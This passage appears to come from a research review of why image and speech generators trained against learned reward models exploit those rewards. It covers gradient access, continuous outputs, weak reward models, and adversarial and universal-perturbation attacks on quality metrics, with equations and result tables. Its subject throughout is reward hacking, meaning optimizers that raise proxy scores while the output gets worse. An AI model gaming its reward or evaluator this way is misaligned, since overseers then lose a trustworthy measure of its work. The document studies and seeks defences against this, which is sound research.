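3. Training bends every denoising step of both images towards ΔR × Δx, after rescaling Δx so that larger differences do not count twice.

ΔR is positive if the second image scored higher and negative if it scored lower, so the update points from the lower-scoring image towards the higher-scoring one. A policy gradient update for a single denoising step often fails to do this.

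To see what this does on average, McAllister and colleagues analysed a simplified version that perturbs the half-finished image once, with random noise of standard deviation σ. The average of ΔR × Δx is then approximately

σ² · J · Jᵀ · ∇R̃(x)

J is the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change to the half-finished image alters the finished one, and Jᵀ is its transpose. R̃ is a smoothed reward, the average reward over the finished images that such changes produce. The method therefore follows the gradient of the smoothed reward without differentiating the reward model itself. McAllister and colleagues warn that raw derivatives can behave poorly, for example by "pointing to effective reward hacking directions".

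A reward with one input shows how blurring could help. Take

r(x) = 0.1x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The first term represents real improvement, and the second is a ripple unrelated to quality. The derivative is 0.1 + cos(100x), so the ripple determines its sign at most points, even though it never changes the reward by more than 0.01. Averaging the reward over a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05 multiplies the ripple by e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and leaves the slope of 0.1 unchanged.

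However, blurring removes only narrow flaws. It would leave unchanged the long, steady slope described by the linear argument for adversarial examples. The factor J · Jᵀ may protect better against that slope, because it shrinks the update in directions in which the generator's images hardly vary. This has the same effect as the limit on score-only training described above, which doesn't reinforce patterns that never appear by chance.

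In their main experiments, McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward that combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgment of whether the image matched its caption. They compared their method with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, and switched off the usual KL penalty so that it would not hide differences. Their method reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster in computing time, or 5 times faster when both used 10 denoising steps instead of 40. Its best score on OneIG-Bench, a separate test of how well images match their prompts, was also higher, at 84.25 against 79.56 for Flow-GRPO.

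Both methods use only scores, so comparing them doesn't test the gradient view. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing it, McAllister and colleagues replaced ΔR × Δx with the reward model's true gradient and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. The best OneIG-Bench score was 83.73, almost the same as with ΔR × Δx. If direct access to the gradient caused training to exploit the reward model's flaws, one would expect a larger drop. The benchmark measures agreement with the prompt, so it could miss fine noise, but the result is still some evidence against the view.

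Also passing the gradient back through the denoising steps, as reward backpropagation normally does, lowered the best score to 68.78. Some of the trouble with backpropagation may therefore come from the long chain of derivatives inside the generator, where Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode, rather than from the information in the reward model's gradient.

Kim and Sim still use the reward's gradient but compute it at a different point. At each training step, they first move the generated image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward fastest, then use the gradient there. They make a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. Both changes reduced reward hacking, even though the optimizer still had access to the reward model's gradient at every step. Their results support a narrower version of the gradient view, in which reward hacking comes from following the raw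 gradient of a reward model that small changes can fool.

### Artifacts without the gradient

Image generators trained on scores alone also develop visible flaws in long training runs, which suggests that gradient access is not the whole cause. In McAllister and colleagues' experiments, Flow-GRPO improved images for about 500 epochs (rounds of generating and training), and then stripes and grid patterns began to appear across almost all prompts. The patterns came and went, with strong horizontal stripes at epoch 830 gone by epoch 835. The style of the images also changed abruptly, at times to simple cartoons.

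McAllister and colleagues attribute the stripes to noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, which pushes the generator in random directions. The resulting errors accumulate where they don't affect the reward. They call the stripes reward hacking artifacts, but infer from how the stripes fade that the reward probably penalizes them weakly. If so, the stripes don't exploit the reward model, because they slightly lower the score. A defender of the gradient view can fairly treat this case as drift, a separate problem that more precise updates would reduce.

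Drift is a less convincing explanation for what happened with their own method. Its images looked best at around 200 epochs. With much longer training, they lost variety and their colours grew steadily more saturated, whereas Flow-GRPO's stripes came and went. A steady trend suggests that something in the reward kept favouring it. PickScore eventually fell as the colours became extreme, so the trend more likely came from the vision-language model's half of the reward, either directly or as a side effect of raising that score. Either way, the images got worse with continued training even though the optimizer never used the reward's gradient. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found unrealistic, artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards.

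A learned reward can be exploited without training the generator. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, left the generator's weights alone and searched for starting noise that led to high-scoring images. The generator drew pictures of a requested class, such as a breed of dog, and a classifier scored how clearly each picture belonged to it. Keeping the best of many random draws was enough to cause what they call "verifier hacking". As the search grew, the chosen images became more and more alike, because a classifier that scores one image at a time cannot reward variety. They also tried using the true gradient to adjust the starting noise, but this had no significant advantage over a search that only compared scores.

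That result applies narrowly because a generator with fixed weights filters out many of the strange patterns an optimizer might otherwise exploit using the gradient. The loss of variety is also a different failure from high-frequency noise. The classifier's score does not measure variety, and any optimizer that raises such a score will tend to reduce variety. Gradient access seems more relevant to high-frequency noise than to failures like this.

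### Discrete outputs with a gradient

Defenders of the continuity view can respond to all the image experiments by pointing out that an exact gradient with respect to the output exists only because the output is continuous. Gradient access may therefore simply be how continuity makes the reward easier to exploit. Withholding the gradient does not fully separate the two explanations, either. McAllister and colleagues' method recovers an approximate gradient from scores by subtracting one image from another, which gives a usable direction because images are arrays of numbers. Subtracting sentences gives nothing comparable. If a score-only method exploits the reward on images, that could support the continuity view, or it could mean that the method recovered enough of the gradient to exploit the reward.

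The cell with discrete outputs and a gradient avoids this ambiguity but has few examples. One comes from speech generation, where some systems produce a sequence of tokens that stand for short pieces of sound, and another network turns the tokens into audio. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) introduced DiffRO, in which a reward model takes the tokens directly as input. DiffRO passes the reward model's gradient back through Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of token sampling.

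Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, used DiffRO to make speech more emotional and found that the generator learned to fool the reward model by adding mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the speech from 1 to 5. DiffRO raised the rating for emotional expression from 3.27 to 3.65 but lowered the rating for naturalness from 3.65 to 3.61. Ordinary training on emotional recordings raised naturalness to 3.72. Wang and colleagues argue that the exact size and direction of the gradient amplify any flaw in the reward model.

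The gradient view predicts this result, since the exploits appeared even though the output was made of tokens. But the evidence is modest. The fall in naturalness is well within the margin of error, and no run used the same reward model with only its scores, so the clicks might have appeared without the gradient. Speech tokens are also closer to image pieces than to words, because a token can add a click without changing the sentence's meaning, while a stray word usually changes it.

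The prediction did worse with written text. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) left a language model's weights unchanged and intervened only where the model was unsure of the next token. There, they used the reward model's gradient to choose a token to insert, let the language model continue, and kept the highest-scoring of a few continuations. They compared this method with best-of-n on a set of difficult exam questions, at similar computing times. Best-of-n showed overoptimization as n grew to 48, with its accuracy rising and then falling while its reward kept climbing. The gradient-guided method tried at most eight continuations at a time, and its accuracy rose throughout while its reward levelled off.

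So the method with the gradient overoptimized less than the one without it, the reverse of what the gradient view predicts. But it also optimized less hard, since its reward stopped rising, and best-of-n showed little overoptimization too when n was small. Lin and Zhang found that reward gradients for tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning, and that sampling tokens in proportion to them often produced incoherent text, so they took only the top candidate. Because the gradient was weak, approximate and used sparingly, this result is poor evidence of what an accurate gradient would do to a language model in a long training run. Work on language models that generate text by diffusion is more directly relevant.

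In the speech experiments, a better reward model removed most of the harm. Wang and colleagues retrained the reward model on human-labelled recordings, mixtures of recordings, and adversarial examples, then trained the speech generator with the same kind of gradient as before. Naturalness rose to 3.81 and emotional expression to 3.78, the highest scores of any version they tested.

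## The view that weak reward models are the cause

The speech result fits a simpler explanation, in which neither the kind of output nor the training method matters much. Image reward models miss much of what people notice, so any optimizer that keeps raising their scores will eventually produce images that are bad in ways the scores don't measure.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests how these gaps arise. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model learns nothing from qualities that both images in a pair share. If nearly all the tennis rackets in the training pairs had straight handles, people's choices contain little information about bent ones, and the reward model may score a bent racket as highly as a straight one. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, gives a reason why text may suffer less. Some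 text rewards can check whether an answer is correct, whereas image rewards are often imperfect imitations of human preferences.

If weak reward models are the cause, exploitation should appear even when a generator produces discrete tokens and the optimizer receives only scores. The kind of damage should also depend on what the reward fails to measure.

### An image generator without continuous outputs

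Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates images much as a language model generates text. In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a tokenizer that reduces a 384 by 384 pixel image to a grid with one position for every 16 by 16 pixels, and assigns each position one of 16,384 codes. The model learns to pick these codes one after another, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

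An image is therefore 24 × 24 = 576 tokens of 14 bits each, or 8,064 bits. That is close to the 7,800 bits in a 500-token text. The finished picture has 442,368 pixel values, but the generator can change them only through the 576 tokens.

Hong and colleagues also trained without the reward's gradient. They used reinforcement learning, which they contrast with methods that differentiate the reward. They took their training prompts from *T2I-R1*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), who trained the same generator with GRPO, an algorithm that needs only scores. One of the rewards could not have supplied a useful gradient anyway, because it counts which of the requested objects a detector finds, and that count usually stays the same when pixels change slightly.

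### What each reward did to the images

The experiments compared three rewards. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences between images. GDino uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to check the image for the objects in the prompt. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS and GDino. Hong and colleagues trained the generator for about 3,000 steps and also tracked scores that it was not training on.

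Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on GDino or ORM steadily raised that reward but lowered HPS, DeQA (a measure of image quality) and an aesthetics score. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetics score but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore and two other general scores did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

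Each proxy has its own biases, so a fall in one while another rises does not prove that the images got worse. The images themselves are stronger evidence. Training on HPS made colours unnaturally strong, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes built around a central object. All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

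Human judgements from Jiang and colleagues also support this view. They trained several versions of Janus-Pro on different rewards and asked people to judge the visual quality of four of them. The generator, its tokens and the training method were the same for all four. One version's only reward was the probability of a "yes" from a model that answers questions about the image, such as "a red dog?". It scored highest of all the versions on complex prompts in T2I-CompBench, a test of prompt following, rising from 0.356 before training to 0.405. But its score for visual quality was only 0.218, while the other three scored between 1.775 and 2.063. The four scores add up to 6, as they would if first place earned three points and last place none, so people apparently ranked this version last almost every time.

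Discrete outputs did not prevent a loss of variety either. The generator in these experiments writes a plan in words and then produces the image tokens. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the image tokens, a measure of variety among images for the same prompt fell from 6.98 to 6.26.

### A test with intact and broken objects

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether existing rewards penalize structural artifacts. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but human annotators had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A reward received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

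| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetics score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (their own) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

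With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually pick the clean image in 43% to 57% of them. HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing, while MANIQA and the aesthetics score tended to rate the flawed image higher. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four.

ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters. Its score is the probability that it answers "no", rather than "yes", when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and improved only the question, using an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote it based on examples the previous version had got wrong. They tuned the question on about 200 generated images and do not mention a separate test set, so the 80% figure may be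 optimistic. Still, an existing network could detect many of these flaws when asked about them, which suggests that the other rewards failed because they gave too little weight to structure, not because the task was too hard.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained the generator again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the realism of the results on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge:

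| Reward used in training | Janus-Pro-1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, as the weak-reward view predicts. But the original rewards did better than the pictures of distorted limbs suggest. With the smaller generator, each of them improved realism compared with no reward training, so GPT-4o's scores show no overoptimization there by the end of training.

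The larger generator is a clearer case. Training it on HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416, while the aesthetics rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653. A reward that favours attractive colours and gives little weight to structure would be expected to cause these changes. The experiment used neither continuous outputs nor reward gradients, so they cannot have been the cause.

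Developers can also repair the reward model while the generator trains. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) treats generated images scoring higher on average than reference images as a warning sign, and retrains the reward model alongside the generator to keep it in line with the reference images. This reportedly reduced reward hacking under GRPO, which supports the view that the reward model matters. However, the retraining could have made the reward model less sensitive to adversarial patterns, filled gaps in what it covers, or both, so the result does not show which problem was at fault.

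### Changes that the reward does not register

In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) offer a mathematical explanation of how quality can fall without lowering the reward. They train a fast diffusion model to reproduce the images that a slower one makes from the same noise. A fixed encoder, such as CLIP, summarises each image as a list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists.

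Suppose the encoder f turns an image x with D values into a list of d numbers, where d is smaller than D. For a small change of size ε in direction v,

f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + ε · Df(x) · v

Df(x), the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, has d rows, one for each output number, and D columns, one for each pixel value. Its null space, the set of directions it sends to zero, therefore contains at least D − d independent directions. A small step along any of them leaves the encoder's summary, and any smooth reward computed from it, unchanged to first order. An encoder that turns 150,528 pixel values into 768 numbers has at least 149,760 such directions.

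That number alone is weak evidence of a reward model's quality, because people do not notice most small pixel changes, and a perfect reward would ignore those too. A direction is a blind spot only if people care about the change and the encoder discards it. The argument also applies only to small steps, since a large change in the same direction may well alter the summary.

A blind spot is the reverse of an adversarial direction, because people see a difference but the reward hardly changes. With excessive saturation, people see the change and the reward responds to it, but the reward keeps rising after saturation passes the level people prefer, so this is neither a blind spot nor an adversarial direction.

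A generator gains no reward by moving into a blind spot, but the reward does not push it back out either. If each of T updates adds a random step of size s in such a direction, the typical distance after all of them is

s × √T

Random movement grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of updates, so after 3,000 updates the distance is about 55 times the size of one step. Movement can also be a side effect of optimizing the reward. The same weights control many properties of an image, so an update that makes an object easier to detect may also distort its shape. If this side effect pushes the model in the same direction each time, the distance grows in proportion to T instead. A KL penalty limits both kinds of movement, whether or not they affect the reward.

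This kind of drift is reward hacking in the strict sense only when a broken object is an easier way to earn the score than an intact one. For example, a detector that finds both a person and a bear in a merged body gives the generator full credit, even though the picture isn't what the user wanted.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues observed the predicted pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion with a policy gradient method. Their standard run lasted 20 epochs. When they extended it to 50, the images stayed good for a few more epochs and then got worse. By epoch 35, the images had structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize.

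The theory also suggests that adding encoders should help, because a change then goes undetected only if it lies in the null space of every encoder. The evidence is mixed. The experiments measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On 64-by-64-pixel images, a reward with four encoders reached 18.60 and CLIP alone reached 18.84, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. With Stable Diffusion, four encoders reached 26.36 and CLIP alone 27.42. But adding only LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, to CLIP worsened FID on the small images to 23.21. The choice of encoders seems to matter at least as much as their number.

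### Early evidence from the TIA2 benchmark

Researchers linked overoptimization in image generators to poor reward models two years before the Janus-Pro experiments. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced TIA2, a benchmark of 550 prompts and 27,500 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and a majority said yes for about 42% of the images.

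The next test measured how often a reward model scored a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where chance would give 50%. On prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, the averages were 56.5% for BLIP-2, 59.5% for CLIP, 65.7% for ImageReward and 73.1% for PickScore. BLIP-2 and CLIP learned from images and captions, without the human preference data used for the other two.

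Kim and colleagues compared the reward models using best-of-n sampling, keeping the image each model scored highest out of 16, 64 and 256. With BLIP-2, the selected images got worse as n increased. The better reward models generally led to better images, but some of those selected with ImageReward showed objects only partly in view.

They also proposed a correction, TextNorm. It compares the score of image y under its own prompt x₀ with its scores under m similar but incorrect prompts, such as "three dogs" when the user asked for two:

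corrected reward = e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) / (e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) + e^(r(x₁, y)/τ) + … + e^(r(xₘ, y)/τ))

Here τ sets how strongly differences in the score affect the corrected reward. An image that scores about as well under "three dogs" as under "two dogs" gets a low corrected reward, even if its original score was high. Combined scores from ImageReward and PickScore, corrected this way, raised the figure for counting prompts to 80.7%.

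Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the old and new rewards and asked people to compare the results. When they trained on selected high-scoring images, the TextNorm version won about twice as many comparisons on matching the prompt as the versions trained on the other rewards, with similar image quality. The policy gradient method of Black and colleagues improved prompt matching more but lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the people who labelled TIA2 had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts. If so, the improved reward still didn't measure image quality well, and the stronger optimizer lowered quality more as a result.

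They conclude that overoptimization is especially noticeable when a reward model's scores match people's judgments poorly. However, their evidence that overoptimization depends on the degree of agreement comes mostly from sample images, and they used each reward model to choose when to stop training against it. A poor reward model could therefore have made the results worse both by steering training badly and by selecting a bad checkpoint.

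### Why images might still reach the flaws sooner

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the continuity view. Weak reward models explain why there are flaws to exploit, but text reward models have flaws too, and weakness alone doesn't explain why optimization would find them sooner with one kind of output than with another. To attribute the whole difference between images and text to the reward models, one would have to show that the difference disappears when the two models are equally good.

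None of these experiments compares token-based and continuous generators on the same reward. Hong and colleagues showed that a generator writing tokens can exploit an image reward, but they did not train a diffusion model on the same rewards, so they could not show that it does so as quickly as one with continuous outputs. Image tokens may also behave more like continuous values than words do. Swapping one of 16,384 codes for a similar one may change a small patch only slightly, whereas swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

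Proponents of the weak-reward view can answer that the flaws in Janus-Pro's images were large and obvious. A generator doesn't need tiny, precise pixel changes to draw a person with an extra arm. But better reward models have not removed the problem so far. Ban and colleagues' large reward model still led to overoptimization, although larger reward models do help with text.

The training method can also affect the results when the reward stays the same. Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared their policy gradient method with reward backpropagation, using the same rewards and amount of training. With Stable Diffusion and the four-encoder reward, FID was 26.36 for the policy gradient and 29.56 for backpropagation. Weakness in the reward cannot explain that gap by itself. But the backpropagation runs also sent the gradient through only some of the denoising steps and used no fresh randomness during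 generation, so access to the gradient may not explain it either.

The same experiments offer only weak support for the continuity view. Tighkhorshid and colleagues report that overoptimization began later with images of 64 by 64 pixels than with Stable Diffusion's images of 512 by 512, and they attribute this to the smaller search space. Their numbers do not fit that explanation well. Stable Diffusion works on a latent grid of 16,384 numbers and took 5 denoising steps in their runs, for a total of 81,920 numbers per image. The 64 by 64 generator worked directly on 12,288 pixel values but took 8 steps, for a total of 98,304. It also trained with a KL penalty, which the Stable Diffusion runs lacked and which could have delayed overoptimization whatever the size of the images.

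## Whether image exploits behave like adversarial examples

Weak reward models can explain why a generator leaves out objects or merges two bodies into one. The continuity view is narrower. Kim and Sim put it most plainly when they describe reward hacking in diffusion models as a form of adversarial attack. If they are right, it should be possible to raise an image's learned score with changes that nobody can see. The exploits that trained generators find should come from the same sensitivity, and a reward that reacts less to small changes should be harder to exploit.

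### Raising a score without improving the picture

Much of the evidence on invisible changes comes from no-reference quality metrics, which are neural networks that rate a picture without comparing it to an undamaged original. Developers train them on human ratings, much as they train reward models, but the metrics do not take a prompt as input. One such metric, MANIQA, did worse than guessing on the broken objects in Janus-Pro's pictures.

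Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, attacked 15 such metrics in nine ways, always using the metric's gradient to raise its score. Four attacks compute a separate change for each image. The simplest takes one step, moving every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the score, and the others take ten smaller steps. Two more are designed to make the change less visible, either by putting it mainly in textured areas or by holding the average squared difference from the original fixed. The remaining three add one fixed pattern to every image. Most attacks could change a pixel value by at most 10/255, about 4% of the brightness range, but two of the fixed patterns could reach 25/255.

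To compare the metrics, Antsiferova and colleagues rescaled each one so that its scores for the original images ran from 0 to 1, then converted all of them to a common scale. Their results for nine of the metrics depend heavily on the attack. The "shift" columns give the distance between the scores before and after an attack, with a minus sign if the scores fell.

| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Shift, ten-step attack | Shift, one optimized pattern for all images |
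|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 | −0.390 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 | −0.024 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 1.063 | 0.295 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 | 0.632 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 1.011 | 0.756 |
| KonCept | 0.328 | 1.248 | 0.419 |
| Linearity | 0.683 | 1.284 | 1.022 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 2.054 | 1.151 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 | 1.705 |

On average, the attacks raised the scores of all 15 metrics. FPR's scores rose by more than two and a half times their range before the attacks. MANIQA had the smallest average gain, but only because the fixed patterns failed against it. It ranked twelfth out of 15 in resistance to the ten-step attack. CLIP-IQA, which uses the same network as many reward models, was the most resistant to that attack, but its scores still rose substantially.

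The changes may have been visible. Antsiferova and colleagues did not analyse how the attacked images looked to people, and a 4% change to every value can show up as grain in a clear sky. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied visibility for four quality metrics in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*. They limited the attack with mathematical models of the smallest differences people notice, then checked the results in experiments with human observers. All four metrics were vulnerable. The test used only 12 images, by Antsiferova and colleagues' count, but a few clear cases are enough to show that changes people don't notice can fool a metric.

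Developers can make a metric more resistant to attack, though this usually makes it less accurate. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. The first, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training data. Nobody has rated those images, so developers take the human rating of the original and lower it according to how much the attack damaged the picture. The second penalizes large gradients during training. The third, which the paper proposes, inserts a layer that preserves distances, so that two nearly identical inputs cannot move further apart as they pass through it. Developers then remove 10% of the network's weights and briefly retrain the rest.

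For KonCept, one of the metrics in the earlier benchmark, the gain under the eight-step attack combines five attack sizes, from 2/255 to 10/255.

| Defence | Rank correlation with human ratings | Gain, eight-step attack | Gain, one pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 1.190 | 1.276 |
| Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.078 | 0.633 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.250 | 0.419 |
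| Distance-preserving layer | 0.884 | 0.534 | 0.396 |

Adversarial training removed over 90% of the gain from the eight-step attack but only half of the gain from a fixed pattern. It helped Linearity much less, reducing the eight-step gain only from 1.821 to 1.373. Reading many pixels therefore does not inevitably make a model sensitive to small changes. However, no defence here removed that sensitivity in every case, and scores from the most resistant versions of KonCept agreed less with people's scores.

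Reward model developers already use a mild defence of this sort. Ban and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images and added noise to each pixel, so that their reward model would depend less on these low-level properties. Random noise gives little protection against changes designed to fool a model, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with classifiers. Training a generator against Ban and colleagues' reward model still led to overoptimization.

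### One pattern that works on many images

A generator has to raise the reward on thousands of prompts with a single set of weights, so the fixed patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, are the closest parallel to what it could learn. Antsiferova and colleagues built them by averaging the one-step changes for many images, by optimizing a single pattern directly on batches of images, or by training a second network to produce one from random noise. They then added the pattern to images that hadn't been used to make it.

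Whether such a pattern can work depends on how much the reward's gradients for different images have in common. For small changes, adding a pattern v to every image raises the average reward by about

ḡ₁v₁ + ḡ₂v₂ + … + ḡₙvₙ

where ḡᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, averaged over all images. If the gradients of different images were unrelated, they would cancel in the average and no fixed pattern would do much. But even a slight resemblance is enough. If c is the correlation between the gradients of two typical images, the best fixed pattern achieves about √c of the gain available from a pattern made for one image, under the same bell-curve assumption as in the linear argument.

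With c = 0.01, the two gradients would look almost unrelated, but the fixed pattern would still achieve a tenth of the individual gain. In the earlier example, the gain would be 31 standard deviations of a random change instead of 310, or 0.31 points of reward instead of 3.1. The reward model would predict that people prefer each altered image to its original 58% of the time. An optimizer would need well over a hundred images to separate the shared part of the gradients from their differences, which is few by the standards of reward training.

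The experiments roughly fit this account. The optimized pattern raised the scores of 13 of the 15 metrics. It was weaker than the ten-step attack against all of them, even though it could change each pixel value by more. Patterns trained on two photograph collections produced the same ranking of the metrics, so they did not rely only on quirks of one collection.

Trained generators also tend to repeat one exploit across prompts. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how generators trained on human-preference rewards settle into recurring styles, colours or visual templates. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of policy gradient training for image generators, describes how scores keep rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated. Like universal perturbations, these exploits work on many images, but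 they are visible to people.

### What stands between the optimizer and an invisible pattern

Unlike an attacker, a generator cannot set each pixel value separately, and its output passes through several stages before the reward model scores it.

One of those stages is the latent decoder. In Stable Diffusion, each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with 192 colour values, corresponds to only four latent numbers, which limits the generator's control over fine detail. It may therefore produce a visible texture where an adversarial example would have an invisible pattern.

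A CLIP-based reward model then shrinks the image before scoring it, for example from 512 by 512 to 224 by 224. At those sizes, each value the model reads is roughly an average of five values in the original. To a first approximation, about 81% of the directions in which the pixels could change have no effect on the score. The finest patterns fall mostly in those directions, so an exploit has to be somewhat coarser, which makes it easier to see. But the linear argument already used only the 150,528 values that remain, so shrinking doesn't weaken it.

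The protection from shrinking images depends on whether the optimizer can account for the shrinking. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) tested 25 defences on quality metrics. Without a defence, the attacks shifted a metric's score by 60% of its range on average. Resizing the images after the attack cut the shift to 14%, but the shift was 81% when the attacker included the resizing in the gradient calculation. Flipping each image left to right cut the shift to 10% when the attacker ignored the flip, but the shift was 88% when the attack allowed for it. The results varied widely between metrics and attacks. Reward training clearly corresponds to an attacker who accounts for the defence, because reward backpropagation runs through the resizing step and policy gradient methods use scores that the reward model gives after resizing.

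Applying a Gaussian blur to attacked images made the metrics agree less with human ratings than they did with no defence, even when the attacker had not accounted for the blur. If the attacks consisted only of fine grain, one might expect blurring to help more. Part of the reason it didn't is that blurring also removes detail that quality metrics use, since it lowered agreement on unattacked images too.

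The weights impose another limit, because a change that helps with one prompt affects the images for all the others. Many developers also train only a small addition to the weights. When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, they restricted the change in each weight matrix to rank 4. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that leaves 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Such an update is better suited to producing a broad change across all images, such as stronger colours or a recurring texture, than a separate invisible pattern for each one.

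These limits don't rule out invisible exploits. Clark and colleagues list making adversarial examples among the uses of their training method. But reward training doesn't require the pattern to be faint, so a developer who wanted a faint one would have to penalize visible changes, as the attacks on quality metrics do.

Adversarial changes to an image can also be large. Gushchin and colleagues included attacks that only loosely limit the change, such as one that recolours the picture, and the result can still look natural. A generator that saturates every image is closer to this kind of attack than to the faint change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

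### Searching over pixels, noise and weights

If these limits matter, the same reward should lead to different exploits depending on what the optimizer can change. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (Chang, Kim and Ye, 2025) compares two methods of editing 300 existing images to raise their ImageReward scores. One method changes the pixels directly by following the reward's gradient. The other, which the paper introduces, keeps the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fixed and adds a small push to each denoising step, using the gradient to choose the pushes and penalizing their total size.

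| | ImageReward (the proxy) | HPSv2 | Aesthetics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.154 | 0.239 | 6.05 |
| Search over pixels | 1.909 | 0.225 | 5.58 |
| Search over the denoising path | 1.891 | 0.253 | 6.11 |

Both methods used the gradient of the proxy reward and reached nearly the same reward. The search over pixels left most of each picture unchanged but added severe artifacts, and the other two scores fell. The search over the denoising path raised all three scores. In a study with 42 participants that also covered other editing tasks, people rated the quality of the pixel edits at 2.53 out of 5 and the path edits at 3.36. Access to the gradient cannot explain this difference, since both methods had it. The generator kept the path edits among images it could plausibly produce, and the reward model's scores tracked quality better for those images.

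In another test by Chang and colleagues, the reward came from a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, and the task was to turn an object into a similar one. The search over pixels did almost as well as the path method. It raised CLIP's score for how well the picture matched its new label from 0.145 to 0.191, compared with 0.194 for the path method. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's robustness. The result is some of the best evidence for the adversarial account, because the same kind of search stopped producing reward gains that didn't improve the image when the reward resisted small changes. The tasks also differed, so robustness may not be the only reason.

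Direct noise optimization changes neither pixels nor weights. A diffusion model turns random noise z into an image M(z), and the method searches for the noise that maximizes

r(M(z))

*Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adjusts both the starting noise and the fresh noise that Stable Diffusion adds at each of 50 steps. For a 512 by 512 image, the optimizer adjusts about 800,000 numbers, slightly more than the image has pixel values. The search starts over for every image, so the optimizer can find a solution that would not work for any other prompt.

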